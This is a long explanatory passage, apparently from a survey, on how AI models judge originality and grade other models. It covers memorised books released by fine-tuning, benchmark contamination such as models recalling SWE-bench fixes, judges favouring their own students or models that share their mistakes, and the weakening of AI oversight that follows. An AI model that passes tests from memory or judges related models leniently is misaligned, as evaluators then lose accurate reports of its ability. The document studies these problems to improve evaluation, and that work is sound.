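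Claude's score of 1.3% suggests that having seen a source in training is often not enough to recognize it later. Nobody outside the developer can confirm which of the 480 papers Claude was trained on, but it was probably more than 1.3% of them. To judge originality, a model has to recall the right paper from a description in different words, and these two models rarely could. Both are now old, and newer models may do better.

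### Comparing a text with a corpus

When the training data are public, a program can search them directly instead of relying on a judge's memory. The usual method splits a text into n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens, and measures originality as the share of them that don't occur in the training data.

Nonsense scores very well on this measure. To correct for that, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine originality with a quality score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, using the harmonic mean:

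novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

The line "the moon hung low over the silent harbour" has eight words and so four five-word sequences. If three of them are missing from the corpus, the line's originality is 0.75. With a quality of 0.8, its novelty is 1.2/1.55, or about 0.77. A string of random words might have an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.1. Its novelty would be about 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two numbers is 0.55. A line copied in full has a novelty of 0, whatever its quality.

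Padmakumar and colleagues applied this to stories, lines of poetry and answers to practical puzzles written by small open models. Models that had not been trained as assistants scored lower on average than the human-written answers. Making one of these models choose words more randomly raised the originality of its output but lowered the quality, so novelty rose at first and then fell as randomness increased.

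One result shows a weakness of the method. Only 36% of the five-token sequences in the human lines of poetry were missing from the corpus, compared with 71% for lines by the model OLMo 7B Instruct, possibly because the corpus included some of the human poems and the program treated the originals as copies of themselves. The quality scores came from GPT-4o, so any preference it has for predictable text would also affect the novelty scores.

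Exact matching also misses paraphrase, and even replacing every fifth word of a copy is enough to change all its five-word sequences. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compare meanings. They use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The novelty of a text y is its distance from the closest document d in the corpus C:

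novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here φ(y) is the vector for y, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In practice, the program finds the 100 most similar passages in the corpus and uses another model to compare them with the text more closely. It then divides the similarity by the typical similarity for human writing that is not in the corpus. If a model's text has a similarity of 0.66 and human texts typically have 0.60, the result is 1.1, so the model's text is closer to the corpus than human writing usually is.

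This method can catch a paraphrase, but it still counts nonsense as new because nothing in the corpus resembles it. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their tests on maths and factual questions they counted only correct answers. Stories can't be filtered this way because they have no correct answers. Similar meaning also doesn't prove copying, since two papers about the same problem may resemble each other even if one contains a new solution.

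### Fine-tuning can release memorised books

A corpus search can also miss copying because the corpus is incomplete. The clearest evidence comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which examines how fine-tuning affects what a model reproduces from memory. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a writing assistant might. In the main experiment, the fine-tuning passages all came from novels by Haruki Murakami. They then gave the models plot summaries of books by 32 other authors, without any of the books' text.

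The study measured the share of each book's words that appeared in a matching run of at least five words, combining 100 attempts per passage. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on Murakami's writing, the three models reproduced an average of 49% of the other authors' books, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words.

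The 49% figure overstates serious copying. About three quarters of it came from runs of five to nine words, many of which could be ordinary phrases, and no single attempt reached 49%. But some books were reproduced almost in full. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more.

The models had evidently memorised these books earlier, and fine-tuning made the text accessible again. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, training on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels had much the same effect, while training on machine-written stories had very little effect. Llama 3.1 405B shows the same pattern. Before its training as an assistant, it reproduced up to 92% of a book. The assistant version reproduced 11% to 25%, but fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 50% and 80%.

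This makes it harder to judge whether a model's output is original. A model that passes a copying test may fail it after a customer fine-tunes it on unrelated books. Comparing the output with the fine-tuning books can miss the copying, because the copied text can come from an author whose work isn't among them. Checking only the passage that the prompt describes would also miss some copying, because about 40% of GPT-4o's copied runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book.

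Even a search of web text can miss the source of a copied passage. The researchers took the 50 longest copied runs from each book and looked for them in two public web corpora totaling over 8 trillion tokens. About 61% had no exact match, so an n-gram measure based on these corpora would have scored them as new. Ignoring capitals and punctuation produced many more matches, but 13% of the runs longer than 150 words still had no match. The models probably learned them from complete copies of the books, since 80 of the 81 books tested are in known pirated collections.

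### Expert writers and model judges

A text can be new without being good, and psychologists usually define creativity as novelty combined with appropriateness. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers read short passages of fiction by people and by models. The writers judged whether each selected expression made sense, fitted its context and seemed original, and an expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

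Writers were more likely to judge an expression creative if its wording was rare, but they judged only about 9% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be creative. This is weaker evidence against n-gram novelty than it seems, because they rated only 7% of all the selected expressions as original. The stronger evidence is that a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which impressed a writer in context even though its word sequences are ordinary. GPT-5's "whisper that embarrassed the chairs" used very rare wording but did not fit its passage.

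On a separate dataset, a model judge's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences more closely than n-grams did. Model judges were also much better than chance at finding expressions that the writers thought original, but they struggled to spot those that did not fit the context. Saakyan and colleagues note that models have difficulty reproducing expert assessments of whole stories against detailed criteria, such as those Chakrabarty and colleagues collected in 2024. Judging single expressions may be easier, because a judge doesn't need to follow a whole plot or know which other stories have used it.

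### Judging the novelty of research

Desai and colleagues found that recent models can usually tell whether a text's ideas came from a person or an AI. But ideas from either source may be new or old, so identifying the source doesn't establish originality. Model judges often disagree with experts about novelty.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions models had generated from earlier papers with questions researchers had pursued. LLM judges favoured the generated questions, especially when shown both kinds together, while experts preferred the researchers' questions and found many of the generated ones too narrow. A model had also worded the researchers' questions, so a preference for machine-written prose doesn't easily explain the judges' choices.

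However, the judges' comparison was biased toward the generated questions because it set the best of five against a single question from the researchers. If all six were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a generated question would win about five times out of six.

Model judges also avoid extreme scores. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested models on 1,381 research ideas that experts had rated from 1 to 5 for novelty. The models' reasons resembled the experts', but the models' scores clustered in the middle. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found the same tendency in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore sensibly explain how an idea relates to earlier work but still give it an uninformative score.

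The wording of the prompt can affect a model's judgement of originality more than the idea does. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) collected papers from a 2026 machine learning conference whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. It paired each with an idea that a model had generated from only the name of the research area, and asked six judges which was more novel. One prompt mentioned that human reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Leaving this out lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs.

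The researchers assumed that the human idea was always the more novel one. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, most of which the strongest judge had got wrong, and agreed with the assumption in every case. Even if the assumption sometimes fails, when a judge gives opposite answers about the same pair, one of the answers must be wrong.

Giving the judges abstracts of related papers helped less than one might expect. In one case, a judge first rated a combination of two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had. After reading about each concept in separate papers, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another, a judge correctly identified an idea as a mix of known components, but called it novel after reading abstracts that didn't include them. It seems to have relied on the abstracts instead of what it had learned in training. The researchers examined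 only ten cases, so these two don't show how often this happens.

### NovBench and its memorisation checks

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares models' written comments on novelty with those of peer reviewers for 1,684 papers from a 2023 conference on language processing. For each paper, a model receives the sentences in which the paper's authors describe what is new about it, and writes positive, neutral and negative comments.

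Coverage measures the share of the reviewers' points that closely resemble something the model wrote. No model exceeded 27%. A second measure compares the mix of positive, neutral and negative comments. If the reviewers' comments are 80% positive and 20% negative, and the model's are 60% positive and 40% negative, the score is 0.8. GPT-4o scored about 0.7. A model could score well on this measure while praising the wrong parts of a paper.

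The models mostly saw only the authors' own claims, and those that also received abstracts of related papers did not consistently do better. A third measure scores how closely the comments match the authors' claims. Human reviewers scored 2.8 out of 5 and GPT-4o up to 3.7, probably because the reviewers drew on their knowledge of the field rather than repeating the claims. NovBench therefore tests whether a model can write like a reviewer more than whether it can check that a claim is new.

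Wu and colleagues ran four checks for memorisation:

- GPT-3.5, which came out before the conference, did about as well as newer models.
- Paraphrasing the authors' claims or deleting some of them changed most scores only slightly.
- When the researchers asked models to continue sentences from the reviews, the models replied that they weren't certain how the sentences went on.
- The researchers compared the results with those for 87 papers from 2020 and reported no substantial difference.

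The first two are reasonable evidence that the models weren't reciting reviews. The third is weak, because the fine-tuning experiments show that a model can memorise a text and still not produce it when asked. The fourth is puzzling, since GPT-4o's coverage was 0.23 on the 2023 papers and 0.11 on the older ones. Memorisation doesn't explain that gap, because the older papers and their reviews have had more time to spread online, so those papers should have scored higher.

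All four checks concern the papers under review and their reviews. None of them tests whether a judge had seen the earlier work that would show a claim isn't new, which is the kind of exposure that matters for originality.

### Does a judge's exposure change its originality scores?

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this. It compares judges with different training cutoffs on 74 scientific ideas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at scoring accepted papers above rejected ones, and the researchers warn that it may have seen the papers in training. But the judges also differed in ability, which could explain the result too. Exposure could also either raise or lower scores, since a model might score a paper higher because it knows the paper's reputation, but should score a copied idea lower if it remembers the source.

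No study seems to have changed only a judge model's training data and measured the effect on its originality scores. The experiment with disguised papers changed what the judge could read while judging, which is easier to control than its training data. It is therefore still an inference, though a plausible one, that exposure in training affects these scores.

The two-model experiment that would show whether exposure raises a judge's scores could also show whether exposure helps the judge recognise copying. Both models would score disguised versions of papers that only one of them had seen in training, along with new ideas written in the same style. If exposure helps, the model that saw the papers should give lower scores than the other model to the disguised versions only. If it also gives lower scores to the new ideas, exposure is making a familiar style look derivative.

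## How does overlap in training data distort test scores and grades?

A model judging originality can't recognise a copy of a paper that wasn't in its training data. In ordinary testing, the more common problem is that the training data included the test questions, so the model can answer from memory and its score overstates its ability. Researchers call this overlap between training data and evaluation material contamination. Most work on contamination concerns the model taking the test, but when another model grades the answers, the grader's training data matters too.

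| Overlap | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tested model has seen the test | Raises it |
| The judge has seen the test or its answers | Lowers it if the judge remembers a different answer from the one in the answer key, unless the tested model gives that answer too |
| The judge and the tested model learned from each other or from the same data | Raises it compared with the scores of unrelated models |

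### When the tested model has seen the test

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. It must change the code so that it passes hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. All of this material is public, and many AI companies train on it.

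OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. To look for memorised tasks, it used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 was given the original fix and had 15 turns to try different approaches, while a judge rated how much each answer revealed that wasn't in the prompt. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID number.

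Since GPT-5 had access to the fixes, its questions could have revealed them. OpenAI had a second judge check the strongest cases for such leaks. The company's announcement doesn't give the number of tasks each model had memorized, so the experiment shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to a model's score.

OpenAI also found that many of the hidden tests were unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the tests pass only if the new code contains a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions. A good programmer would probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembers the original fix could pass.

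Contamination therefore helps most on tasks that models usually fail if they haven't seen them before. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen them would struggle to score much above 84%. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required.

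### How many points does contamination add?

One way to estimate the effect is to disguise the test. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the program does. For example, the class "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved.

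| Model | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's drop is probably larger than it would be on the full benchmark, because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the descriptions lowered it by at most 2 points.

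Disguised code might be harder to work with even for a model that had never seen the original. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. A drop proportional to the one on the older tasks would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of steps the model took is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on the older tasks but by only 8% on the new ones.

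However, not all of the lost points came from memorised answers. General knowledge of a project also helps, just as a programmer who has worked on one for years can legitimately find the right file faster than a newcomer. The disguise removes the benefit of this knowledge along with that of any memory of the fix. Models do seem unusually good at recalling details of these projects. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Liang and colleagues (not the group that tested detectors on TOEFL essays) that models could recall file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere.

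Researchers can also contaminate a model on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B on 15,000 ordinary examples, and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus six maths and science tests, each included three times. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. Contamination raised the score on one maths competition from 21.7% to 40.0% but made no difference on another. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so a contaminated model's score can look like the result of somewhat better training.

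The number of copies of a test in the training data also affects scores. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition maths problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies the models solved nearly all of them. Scores fell back to about zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

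These results may not carry over to large models. The biggest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without having seen the solutions, so it could succeed only by reciting them. Larger models also gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests that fewer than 100 copies might be enough for a leading model. A capable model can also use partial memories. That may be why rewording made so little difference on SWE-bench Verified, where the models could still recognise the code.

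### How OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Security researchers often publish detailed accounts of old vulnerabilities, so Astra might have read how to exploit them during training. OpenAI therefore used a test made after Astra's training, which couldn't have been in its training data.

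OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new version of the test, which the company built from 20 serious vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

| Model | ExploitBench | New version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The 61-point difference between Astra's two scores isn't a measure of contamination, because the new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. OpenAI notes that for some of them a working attack may not be possible under the test's rules. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 points on the old vulnerabilities to 33.5 on the new ones, or to 27.5 if we use the 11.5% that Sol scored when a limit on the number of steps interfered less. The lead should have shrunk if Astra had beaten Sol only by remembering more about the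 old vulnerabilities. With only 20 vulnerabilities, these figures are imprecise, but they make it unlikely that memory explains most of the improvement.

OpenAI also used SRE-Bench, a new benchmark in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and Sol 55.9%. In the launch announcement, OpenAI describes checks of this kind only for cybersecurity.

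New tests can contain old material. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 software projects in a benchmark called RepoBench, all created after the three tested models' training cutoffs. Depending on the model, 68 to 82 of the projects still showed signs of memorisation, compared with about 29 expected by chance at the threshold used. Tests for training data are generally unreliable, but new projects do often reuse old code.

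A benchmark with little contamination can still give wrong scores. In February, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, because the same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in Pro. OpenAI later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Some had tests that rejected correct work, and others had tests that passed incomplete work.

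### When the judge remembers a different answer

Many evaluations give the judge a reference answer, so it only has to check whether the tested model's answer matches. If the judge learned the same answer in training, this is easy and its exposure does no harm. Problems arise when the learned answer differs from the reference, for example because a fact has changed since the judge's training or somebody has corrected a mistake in the reference.

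In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets, replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. Each judge saw two answers to each question. One matched the false reference and should have passed, and the other was the true answer and should have failed. A judge that rejected both would be right 50% of the time, and one that relied only on memory would always be wrong.

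The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a randomly chosen answer of the same type from another question.

| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

In the most severe errors, the judge rejected answers that matched the reference, so this kind of conflict mostly lowers scores. It can also raise them if the tested model and the judge learned the same outdated fact in training, because the judge may then accept an answer that contradicts the reference.

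Several results suggest that memory causes these errors. When Lee and colleagues used a false reference that matched the judge's own answer, the judge's accuracy was almost the same as with the true reference. Judges also made more errors on facts that never change, which they are more likely to have learned firmly, than on facts that change quickly.

Some of the errors may be reasonable, because a random answer to a science question is often absurd and a sensible grader might suspect a misprint in the key. Judges did better when the false reference was plausible, but even then GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%.

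GPT-5, the newest judge in the experiment, had almost no trouble with this. *Task Matters* (2025) had suggested that stronger models might do worse because they have learned more that can conflict with the reference. GPT-5's result is evidence against that, and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 also did much better than the ordinary version. But prompting an older model to reason didn't reliably help. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, random references on SciQ lowered its accuracy by 66 points, up from 49 without that reasoning.

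This experiment measures a judge's knowledge rather than its prior exposure to the test, because a model can learn basic science from thousands of sources without being trained on SciQ.

### Had the essay graders seen the essays?

Essays have no single right answer, but a model judging them could have memorized an essay or the mark a person gave it. This would make the model look better at grading than it is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) audited two public collections of student essays for this problem, one in Portuguese and one in English. The English essays have been public since 2012.

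For the audit's continuation probes, Sunkavalli gave each judge the first 150 words of 50 essays from each collection and had it continue them, always choosing the most likely next token. A program then measured how much of the real essay appeared in the continuation in the same order. Any two essays on one topic overlap somewhat because they share common phrases, so Sunkavalli ran the same test on synthetic control essays generated after all the judges' training had ended. A judge counted as contaminated on a collection if its overlap was more than three standard deviations above its overlap on the controls.

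The test flagged none of the 22 combinations of 11 judges and two collections. A twelfth judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable before the audit, so its marks for the Portuguese essays remain in the results without having been tested this way.

Sunkavalli doesn't treat this as proof that the judges had never seen the essays, because continuation probes only detect text that a model can reproduce word for word. The fine-tuning experiments with novels showed that models can store text without reproducing it. The probes also don't test whether a judge has memorized the marks.

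The synthetic controls may have weakened the test further. Machine-written text is usually more predictable, so a judge might continue a synthetic essay more accurately than an unseen student essay. This would raise the threshold, and a partly memorised student essay could stay below it. Unpublished essays by real students would be a better control.

The marks on the Portuguese essays are some evidence that the judges were not recalling the human marks. The judges' marks correlated with the human marks at only 0.47 to 0.56, and the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. If the judges had been recalling the human marks, they should have agreed more closely with those marks and with each other.

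### When the judge taught the tested model

Developers often train a new model (the student) on answers written by a stronger one (the teacher), then use a strong model to judge the result. If the teacher and the judge are the same or closely related, the judge may favour the student because it has picked up habits that the judge shares. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. It can happen even if the student has never seen the test questions, and the judge isn't grading its own work, so checks for contamination and self-preference could both miss it.

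They distinguish three kinds of relatedness between teacher and judge:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, the researchers needed students that differed only in their teacher. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each teacher's answers. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions of these models that had not been trained as assistants, to reduce the risk that the students had already learned from another chatbot. The three teachers then judged the students' answers in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

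The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate the same students. Suppose GPT-4o's student faces Gemini's student. GPT-4o picks its own student as the winner 60% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above it, which is 20% of the average. The researchers do the same calculation for Gemini and its student, and the score is the mean of the two percentages. A score of zero means that neither judge favours its own student relative to the other judge.

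For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, that score would mean each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins, while the other judge gave that student 38%. The score was 16.4% for the students of Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%.

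GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased judges despite the near-zero results. The score measures disagreement between the two judges, so any bias they share cancels out. If both preferred the same style, they would agree about the students even if people disagreed with them. The main experiment had no human ratings that could reveal a shared bias.

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between teacher and judge, using Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

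| Relation between teacher and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4o taught, GPT-4 Turbo judged) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o taught, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged) | 2.8% |

In the second row, an intermediate model learned from the judge and then taught the student. The bias was nearly as strong as when the judge taught the student directly, so it can pass through a chain of models. This makes the bias hard for an outsider to rule out, particularly since AI labs have reportedly distilled each other's models.

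The bias also depends on how much of the training data the teacher wrote. The researchers replaced part of the teacher's 30,000 answers with answers by people or by a mixture of other models, leaving the teacher's share at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The bias score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared.

The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 5.2% when the teacher only chose the better of two answers for the student to learn from, and −2.7% when the student just saw four of the teacher's answers in the prompt.

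Recognition is unlikely to be the cause. When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. But a small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the students' answers did carry traces of their teachers.

Style seems to be an important part of those traces. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 17.5%. It fell to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when the model removed their formatting. These drops would fit a preference for predictable text, since a student's answers should be predictable to its teacher, but the researchers did not measure perplexity.

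The effect of preference leakage on public rankings is harder to estimate. The researchers count three Vicuna models as GPT-4's students. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, ranked these models an average of 1.33 places higher than a ranking based on human votes did. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three models, the difference is about one place, and the two rankings also use different questions.

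### When two models make the same mistakes

Models can be related even if neither was trained on the other's outputs, because most developers train on much of the same public text, including the same errors. This matters because people often treat agreement between models as a sign that an answer is correct.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are correct. An answer it accepts has an 82% chance of being correct. If a second judge with the same error rates also accepts the answer, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to 95%. But if the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 82%.

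Mistakes that the judge shares with the tested model are worse, because the tested model then gives the wrong answers that the judge is most likely to accept. If the judge accepts 60% of these wrong answers instead of 20%, an accepted answer has only a 60% chance of being correct.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. It measured the similarity of two models by how much their mistakes overlap, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. One judge, Gemma 2 27B, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 open models. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. Self-preference may therefore be an extreme case of a wider preference for similar models. The study also found that more capable models make more similar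 mistakes, so this bias could grow as models improve.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, developed two measures of dependence that need only the models' answers. The first looks for questions that both models get wrong, and gives more weight to easy ones:

index = average of easiness × (1 if both fail, otherwise 0 − expected chance that both fail)

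The easiness of a question is the share of other models that answer it correctly. Suppose 90% of the others get a question right, and each of the two models being compared has a 10% chance of failing it. If they fail independently, both will fail 1% of the time, and a shared failure contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.89, to the first measure. On a hard question with an easiness of 0.1, where each model has a 90% chance of failing, a shared failure contributes only 0.1 × (1 − 0.81), or about 0.02. The second measure is whether two models that both fail a multiple-choice question choose the same wrong option more often than that option's general popularity would explain.

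The researchers applied both measures to 18 models from six families. Models from the same family often failed together, but so did some from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. The measures can't show whether shared data, distillation or something else caused the overlap.

Kuai and colleagues then had three of the models judge the others' answers. For each model being judged, they compared the share of accepted answers that were correct with the judge's overall share. A judge's acceptances tended to be less reliable for models that shared its mistakes, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two measures. They had calculated the dependence from questions on biology and psychology and tested the judges on law and business, so the link isn't limited to one set of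 questions. The link was slightly weaker on a maths test.

Part of this link may come from the models' accuracy. Weak models give more wrong answers, so even an impartial judge's acceptances are less reliable for them, and there is more room for shared failures. The ordinary correlation between the judge's and the tested model's errors partly adjusts for this. On the first test, that measure had a correlation of only 0.06 with the judge's unreliability. Comparing models of equal accuracy would show how much of the link remains.

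Knowing which judges shared mistakes also did little to improve accuracy in this experiment. A majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%. Also reducing the weight of judges that shared mistakes with each other or with the tested model raised it to 88.2%. With only three judges, there may have been few independent opinions to favour.

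## How should evaluation and oversight correct for familiarity?

Adjusting a three-judge vote for shared mistakes barely improved its accuracy, but people who run evaluations can also choose the test material and the judges, decide what the judges see, and correct the scores afterwards. These steps deal with different errors. For example, a judge can still overrate its own style on a new test that stops models from reciting answers.

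### Choosing the material

Evaluators can reduce the effect of familiarity by using material newer than a model's training data. Pombal and colleagues, for example, used only LiveCodeBench problems dated after 4 January 2025 in their study of self-preference. A cutoff date works only for models whose training data ended earlier, so evaluators must move it forward with each generation of models, and someone has to keep writing new problems. Scores from different years then come from different tests, which makes progress harder to measure.

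Test material published after a model's release date is less likely to have been in its training data than material published just after its official knowledge cutoff. Even then, new material can contain old code or come from an author whose style appears in the training data.

Private tests let evaluators use older material, such as the unpublished ICML reviews, but outsiders can't check the questions for flaws like those in SWE-bench Verified. Each run on a company's servers also makes the test less private, unless the company agrees not to keep the questions or train on them.

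If neither new nor private material is available, evaluators can use matched controls to estimate how much familiarity affects a model's scores. They compare the score for each item with the score for a version that is as similar as possible but less likely to have appeared in the training data, such as the same software project with its files and functions renamed. The difference is a good estimate only if the two items are equally hard. Machine-written controls are cheap to produce but usually too predictable to give a reliable estimate.

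### Choosing the judges

The simplest precaution is not to let a model judge its own work, as *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) recommends. It also shouldn't judge closely related models or models trained on its answers. A judge from another company is a better choice, though it may still share mistakes with the model it judges.

Evaluators can also screen possible judges for self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this for 20 models without human labels. All 20 answered the same 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote no answers themselves, scored each answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders.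 The bias score is

bias = (share of pairs where the model picks its own answer in both orders) − (share of other models' pairs where it picks an arbitrarily designated answer in both orders)

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, because it picked its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs. Nine of the 20 models significantly undervalued their own answers and eight overvalued them. Only three had a small bias and reliably picked the better of two answers when the difference was large. Scoring the answers cost $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators.

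The subtraction doesn't remove general preferences for a style or for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will pick its own answer more often, which raises the first share. The second share doesn't rise to match, because the longer answer in a pair is the designated one only about half the time. The screening can therefore find judges that overrate their own work, but it can't show whether recognition, style or predictability is the cause.

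GPT-5 and Gemini judged which pairs were "equally good". Three human experts agreed with their classification for 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult. The results for individual kinds of task are less reliable because the paper gives conflicting figures for them.

A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one model. Pombal and colleagues had five judges from different families vote on whether answers met the criteria in IFEval. The majority verdict was at least as accurate as the individual judges' verdicts and showed less self-preference, but some remained.

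Suppose each of five judges wrongly passes 10% of other models' failures, but one of them passes 30% of its own failures. If the panel decides by majority vote and the judges make mistakes independently, it will pass 1.8% of that model's failures and 0.9% of everyone else's. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about one, but the panel is still about twice as likely to pass a failure by that model. The panel helps less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

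Pombal and colleagues found that the quality of the judges on the panel mattered more than the variety of model families. Leaving out criteria on which judges often disagreed also lowered self-preference, though this may remove the hardest parts of a test. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo, as the only judge, ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did and Anthropic's lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced this bias.

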